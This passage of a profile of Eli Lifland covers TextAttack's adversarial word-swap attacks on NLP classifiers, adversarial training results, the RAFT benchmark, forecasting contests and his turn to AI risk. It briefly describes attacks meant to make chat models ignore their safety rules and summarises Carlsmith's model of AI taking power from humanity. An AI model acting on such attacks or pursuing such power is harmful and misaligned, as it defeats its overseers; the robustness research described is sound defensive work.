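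Yoo and colleagues judged the genetic algorithm to be generally worse than beam search. It used more queries in 11 of the 15 conditions and had a higher success rate in only one. It did worse than plain greedy search in five of the six conditions with Yelp reviews but better in all nine with shorter texts. It beat TextFooler's ranked search in 14 of the 15 conditions, which makes it more likely that the small gap under TFAdjusted's constraints was real.

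In the random-order test, ranking the words made no clear difference on MR, where the gap of 0.6 percentage points is well within sampling error for the 500 sentences attacked. But on Yelp reviews with HowNet, ranking the words by deletion raised the success rate from 72.3% to 91.9%.

The choice of synonyms and constraints again affected the success rate more than the choice of search method. On Yelp, beam search succeeded against BERT 42.7% of the time with the counter-fitted embeddings, 67.3% with WordNet and 95.6% with HowNet. On the same reviews, the success rates of the search methods in the table differed by at most about 17 points.

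For texts of a sentence or two, Yoo and colleagues recommended beam search, which takes little computation at that length. For longer texts, or when time is short, they recommended a greedy search with word ranking. They recommended beam search or particle swarm for researchers who want the highest success rate on long texts, regardless of the computation required.

The exact query counts may be too low. TextAttack's *Releases* page lists a later fix for a bug that made the software report too few queries on average, and it is unclear whether the bug affected these experiments. Some methods used a hundred times as many queries as others, so only a very large error would change the recommendations.

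### Training models against attacks

A fast search matters most for adversarial training, which may need thousands of examples. In *TextAttack*, Morris and colleagues trained LSTMs on 3,000 film-review sentences, comparing an ordinary model with versions trained against TextFooler or DeepWordBug, the group's earlier misspelling attack. The table gives each model's accuracy on clean text and under attack.

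| Training | Clean text | Under TextFooler | Under DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.30% | 2.23% | 23.46% |
| Against TextFooler, 20 rounds | 61.85% | 29.63% | 40.09% |
| Against DeepWordBug, 75 rounds | 73.16% | 13.42% | 44.74% |

Training against TextFooler made the LSTM much harder to fool but also much less accurate on unaltered text. TextFooler's attack success rate, the share of correctly classified sentences on which it fooled the model, fell from about 97% to about 52%. Training against DeepWordBug lowered accuracy on unaltered text by only four points. It also gave some protection against TextFooler, although DeepWordBug misspells words and TextFooler replaces them.

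These gains seem to contradict the "Reevaluating" paper, where training BERT on TextFooler's examples brought no significant gain in robustness, but the two tests used different models and training methods. In the BERT test, the group extended the training set only once. For the LSTM, TextAttack replaced the original texts with altered ones and periodically regenerated them to target the model's current weaknesses. The LSTM may have lost clean accuracy because it stopped seeing unaltered sentences. TextFooler's tendency to change the meaning could also have reduced accuracy by giving some training sentences the wrong label.

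Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, tested a method between these two, which they called A2T (Attacking to Training). Lifland was not involved. Yoo and Qi trained BERT for one round on clean text and then for three rounds on a mixture of clean and adversarial text. Before each mixed round, they attacked the current model until they had new adversarial examples equal in number to 20% of the training set. Training gave equal weight to errors on both kinds of text.

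They also designed a faster attack, A2T, for the purpose. TextFooler queries the model once per word to rank the words, while A2T uses the model's gradient to rank them all in one pass. With a smaller sentence encoder as well, A2T processed 1,000 IMDB reviews in 5,988 seconds, compared with 17,268 for TextFooler.

The training reduced A2T's success rate on IMDB from 42.9% to 12.7%. TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 66.0% on IMDB, but only from 91.6% to 90.6% on MR, where the 2020 test had found no gain, and it rose slightly on Yelp. Clean accuracy improved a little on all three review datasets, so adversarial training does not always cause the large accuracy loss seen in the LSTM.

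Yoo and Qi also tested the trained BERT on TextFooler examples that had fooled the ordinary version. It classified 94% of them correctly on IMDB and 58% on MR. But a new TextFooler attack still succeeded most of the time on both datasets, because it could search for the trained model's weak points. Testing a model on old adversarial examples can therefore make it look much more robust than it is.

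### Adoption and maintenance

TextAttack became one of the better-known tools in its field. It had 3,113 stars (users' bookmarks) on GitHub on 2 April 2025, up from 2,703 in March 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Stars measure interest more than use, but 64 people had also contributed code by 2025. Later researchers used the software in their own studies, including Dyrmishi and colleagues in their survey of human readers.

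TextAttack's closest rival was *OpenAttack* (2021), a toolkit with 15 attacks. OpenAttack's developers emphasised that it covered every type of attack, worked in more than one language and could run attacks in parallel. TextAttack also gained parallel processing and, later, attacks on Chinese text. According to an undated RepositoryStats page, OpenAttack had 718 stars and its code had last changed two years earlier.

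TextAttack makes it easy to compare attacks unfairly. A user can run two recipes with two commands and compare their success rates, but each recipe keeps the constraints of the paper it came from. The documentation therefore advises against comparing recipes without first giving them the same constraints.

Development of TextAttack slowed for a time, and in April 2025 the newest code on GitHub was from July 2024. But the developers released version 0.3.11 in August 2026, and the documentation now lists 24 attacks, including one that uses invisible characters and look-alike letters. The download page still lists the software as "alpha".

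TextAttack's developers also added a tool for large language models in version 0.3.10. It makes several versions of a prompt by swapping words, sends each to the model and collects the answers. In the example on the download page, the tool sends a small model a prompt to classify "This movie is great!" as positive or negative. The model still answers "positive" when "film" replaces "movie" or "fabulous" replaces "great". This checks whether the answers are consistent, but the tool doesn't search for a version that makes the model fail.

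Attacks on chat models often aim instead to make the model ignore its instructions or safety rules. The attacker can write any prompt that works, so there may be no original text whose meaning has to stay the same. Success also depends on the content of a whole reply rather than a single label. TextAttack's four parts can still describe such an attack, but the goal function is much harder to write.

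## From robustness research to AI safety and forecasting

### A thesis on attacks and misuse

Lifland's undergraduate thesis, dated 1 May 2020, paired the research on attacks with a study of the political effects of language models. Yanjun Qi advised him on the technical half, and Rider Foley, who taught engineering and society, advised him on the other half. Lifland wrote in the abstract that the lack of consistent evaluation motivated the technical work, and that the group was building an open-source library, evidently TextAttack, to address it.

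For the political half, he planned a case study of BERT and two text-generating models, GPT-2 from OpenAI and GROVER, which academic researchers built to write and detect fake news. He intended to interview people who developed or used the models, and to read earlier research and press coverage. He worried mainly about automated disinformation and abusive content, but also mentioned biased models and the lack of models for many languages. The abstract, written in the future tense, contains no findings.

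Lifland noted that some NLP researchers thought progress would continue whatever anyone did, so the field should move as fast as possible without considering the consequences. He also expected models to keep improving, but concluded that researchers had a responsibility to limit misuse.

So Lifland was already thinking about the harms of AI when he left Virginia, mostly harms from people using a working model for bad purposes. His later work is largely about a risk the abstract doesn't mention, misalignment, in which an AI system causes a catastrophe that the people deploying it didn't intend.

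### Ought and the RAFT benchmark

Lifland's first job was as an engineer at Ought, the organisation that developed Elicit, an AI research assistant. He has said that he did AI safety-related work there and was already thinking about the subject.

At Ought he also returned to the problem of measurement. In *RAFT*, Neel Alex, Lifland and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models could do classification work that people usually give to research assistants. Alex and Lifland contributed equally. RAFT stands for Real-world Annotated Few-shot Tasks, and "few-shot" means the model gets only a few examples to learn from.

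The benchmark has 11 tasks, all in English. In one, the model sorts bank customers' questions into 77 categories. In others, it looks for unfair clauses in terms of service or decides whether a paper counts as AI safety research. The researchers chose tasks whose answers would be useful to someone and left out a collection of political claims because a model could find the answers by searching a fact-checking site.

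Each task comes with instructions and 50 labelled examples, about as many as Elicit's users were willing to label. Models may search the web and use the unlabelled test texts, but they get no extra labelled examples for tuning. Earlier benchmarks often allowed such tuning, which can make a model seem better at learning from a few examples than it is.

RAFT uses a score called F1 because plain accuracy can be misleading when one label is much more common than the others. For each label, precision P is the share of texts given that label that deserve it, and recall R is the share of texts deserving the label that get it. Then

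F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The score for a task is the average over its labels, and the overall score is the average over the 11 tasks.

For the human baseline, five crowd workers labelled each of 100 randomly chosen texts per task, and their most common answer was used. The workers had the same instructions and 50 examples as the models. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model when it came out in 2020, received the instructions and the labelled examples most similar to the text it had to label. Its prompt could hold only 2,048 tokens, so the researchers shortened long texts. The last column of the table shows the score for always guessing the most common label.

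| Task | Crowd workers | GPT-3 | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank questions, 77 categories | 0.607 | 0.299 | 0.000 |
| Reading level of news articles | 0.646 | 0.431 | 0.164 |
| Sentences about side effects of drugs | 0.830 | 0.686 | 0.446 |
| Unfair terms of service | 0.627 | 0.574 | 0.471 |
| Legal statements that overrule a precedent | 0.917 | 0.937 | 0.337 |
| AI safety research | 0.609 | 0.656 | 0.344 |
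| Papers to include in a review of charity research | 0.468 | 0.516 | 0.493 |
| Average of all 11 tasks | 0.735 | 0.627 | 0.331 |

The crowd workers beat GPT-3 on eight of the 11 tasks. GPT-3 did especially badly on the bank questions, where 50 examples can't cover 77 categories. But the crowd workers weren't experts, and GPT-3 beat them on the tasks involving legal statements and AI safety research.

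Some of the human scores are uncertain, including the one for the charity task. A constant guess scores 0.493 on that task, which has two labels, so about 97% of the papers must share a label. A random sample of 100 would contain about three papers with the rarer label, so one or two mistakes could change the human score considerably.

Alex and colleagues expected that beating the crowd workers would take substantial advances in models. Eight months later, in May 2022, *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* reported a score of 75.8%, compared with 73.5% for the crowd workers. The method, T-Few, trained a model on the 50 examples instead of placing them in a prompt. Alex and colleagues had suggested that this kind of approach might do better than their GPT-3 baseline.

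RAFT and the Virginia research both addressed the problem that loose rules can inflate scores. An attack looks stronger if it is allowed to change the meaning of a text, and a few-shot model looks stronger if its developers tune it on hundreds of extra examples. In both cases, Lifland and his co-authors proposed common rules and released tools that let other researchers apply them.

But the Virginia attacks searched for inputs on which a model would fail, while RAFT measured average performance on ordinary texts. People judged whether altered texts were valid in the Virginia work, whereas in RAFT they did the same tasks as the models. The RAFT paper's 39 references include neither of the two main Virginia papers, so any influence from one project to the other can only be inferred from the resemblance.

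### Forecasting mathematics and robustness

Lifland's interest in forecasting predates his published research on attacks. Lifland (2022) recalled in *Personal forecasting retrospective* that he joined his first forecasting platform after reading the book *Superforecasting* in about 2018. He became much more active in 2020, when he wanted to predict the course of the COVID-19 pandemic. He later ranked first on INFER, a platform for policy-relevant forecasting questions, where his team, Samotsvety, won the first two seasons.

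In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, announced a contest that combined forecasting and robustness. His group paid for prizes on the forecasting platform Hypermind, where people predicted the best scores AI would have reached on four benchmarks by the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025. MATH contains difficult mathematics problems, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams. The third benchmark tested video recognition.

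The fourth measured robustness, as accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories.

| Benchmark | Crowd's forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 under attack | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began. The 50.3% result came out on the day the forecasts were due to be settled, so the crowd's forecast would have looked much better if the deadline had been one day earlier. Even so, the MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the ranges that the forecasters had given a 90% probability.

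Robustness was the only benchmark on which progress was slower than the crowd expected. Steinhardt found this worrying because it suggested that AI capabilities were improving faster than safety. But this is thin evidence, since the robustness forecast was less than four points too high and the result was within the forecasters' 90% range. The MATH forecast, by contrast, was almost 38 points too low.

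In September 2021, Lifland published predictions of slower progress than the crowd expected on all four benchmarks. He also doubted the crowd's forecast that MATH scores would pass 50% by 2025. By then, models had scored more than 97% on a subset of MATH. He was right to be more pessimistic than the crowd about robustness in 2022, but wrong about the other three benchmarks. Because he was more pessimistic on all four, his correct prediction about robustness is poor evidence that the Virginia research had given him special insight.

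Afterwards he called his MATH prediction "quite poor". Hypermind had limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, but he was 90% sure that even with better software he would have put the chance of a score of 50.3% or higher below 5%. He finished 70th of 146 forecasters, slightly above average.

In *Personal forecasting retrospective*, Lifland wrote that he had underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find after GPT-3 drew many of them to language models. He said he had also paid too little attention to how quickly models mastered earlier language benchmarks. They had passed the human score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, in about a year and a half. RAFT, his own benchmark, had just followed the same pattern.

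Partly because of this result, he moved up his forecast for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. He had previously given it about a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. He moved that date to about 2050 and roughly doubled the chance he gave of it arriving by 2036, to 20%. When a reader asked about the change, he attributed it partly to MATH, partly to second thoughts about his resistance to earlier dates, and partly to the work of Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of AI 2027.

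The next year's results surprised Steinhardt less. In *AI forecasting two years in*, he reported that his own new forecasts had been slightly too high for MATH and too low for MMLU, but that both results were within the range he expected.

### The move into AI risk

After Ought, Lifland co-founded Sage, a start-up that worked on forecasting and better reasoning. He was there full time and thought about AI on the side. By the time he left, he was convinced that AI was the most important problem to work on, but he didn't know whether he would be good at it. In a document called "Experiment: Becoming an AI Thinker", he set out a plan to read about the subject and write down his own views.

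He first planned to work through a series of debates between researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, and people who disagreed with them. Misha Yagudin, a fellow Samotsvety forecaster, instead suggested *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith divided one route to catastrophe into steps. By 2070, people would have to be able to build sufficiently powerful AI and have reasons to do so. The AI would also have to be hard to align with human aims, cause serious failures and take power from humanity.

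Carlsmith estimated how likely each step was if the earlier ones had happened, then multiplied the estimates:

P(catastrophe) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(last step, given all the others).

With this method, moderate disagreements about each step can produce very different totals. Five steps multiply to about 5% if each is given 55%, and to about 33% if each is given 80%. Carlsmith's first total was 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%. Lifland's was 30%, and Kokotajlo's was between 70% and 80%.

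Lifland and Yagudin each read a section, wrote down their thoughts and then compared them. They met three or four times a week for about an hour and a half each time. They spent around six weeks on the report, and at least two months on the whole project, including the report's published reviews. Lifland found it useful to read the reviews alongside the report because he had to decide whom to believe when they disagreed. He thought the final probability was often less valuable than the arguments behind it.

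His public writing changed at about the same time. His posts on the forum LessWrong, under the username elifland, were mostly about forecasting until July 2022. Between August and November of that year, he posted a long guide to what alignment researchers were doing, his review of Carlsmith's report, and a discussion of how to align transformative AI if it arrived very soon. None of the 19 post titles listed from 2021 to May 2025 refers to adversarial examples.

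Lifland has said that Carlsmith's report probably helped a little in getting him to work on AI sooner, because its arguments were more fully worked out than earlier ones. This is more direct evidence of influence than any linking the attack research to his move.

### The Virginia research in later accounts

Lifland's co-authors and biographies now mention the Virginia research mainly as a credential. Scott Alexander, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, described Lifland in the Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027* as a superforecaster who had "co-created TextAttack". (Lifland has pointed out that he isn't officially a superforecaster, although people now use the word for any forecaster with a good general record.) The author page of AI 2027 lists "AI robustness research" among his qualifications.

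Other profiles don't mention this early research. His mentor biography at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, mentions AI 2027, Sage and Elicit. His profile on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, lists "Adversarial ML" first among his interests, but it is undated and links to only one paper, RAFT.

In August 2026, Lifland again described how he started, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP. Asked what newcomers to AI forecasting should do, he advised them to read someone else's work and write a critique or develop a neglected point. He said this had helped him, citing his reviews of Carlsmith's report, the book *What We Owe the Future*, and Tom Davidson's model of how fast AI might advance.

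The "Reevaluating" paper was also a critique of other people's work, and he helped write it more than two years before his review of Carlsmith, but he didn't include it among his examples. His explanation of his move into AI safety begins with his job at Ought and doesn't mention the Virginia research. He didn't say in either account what studying attacks on language models had taught him.
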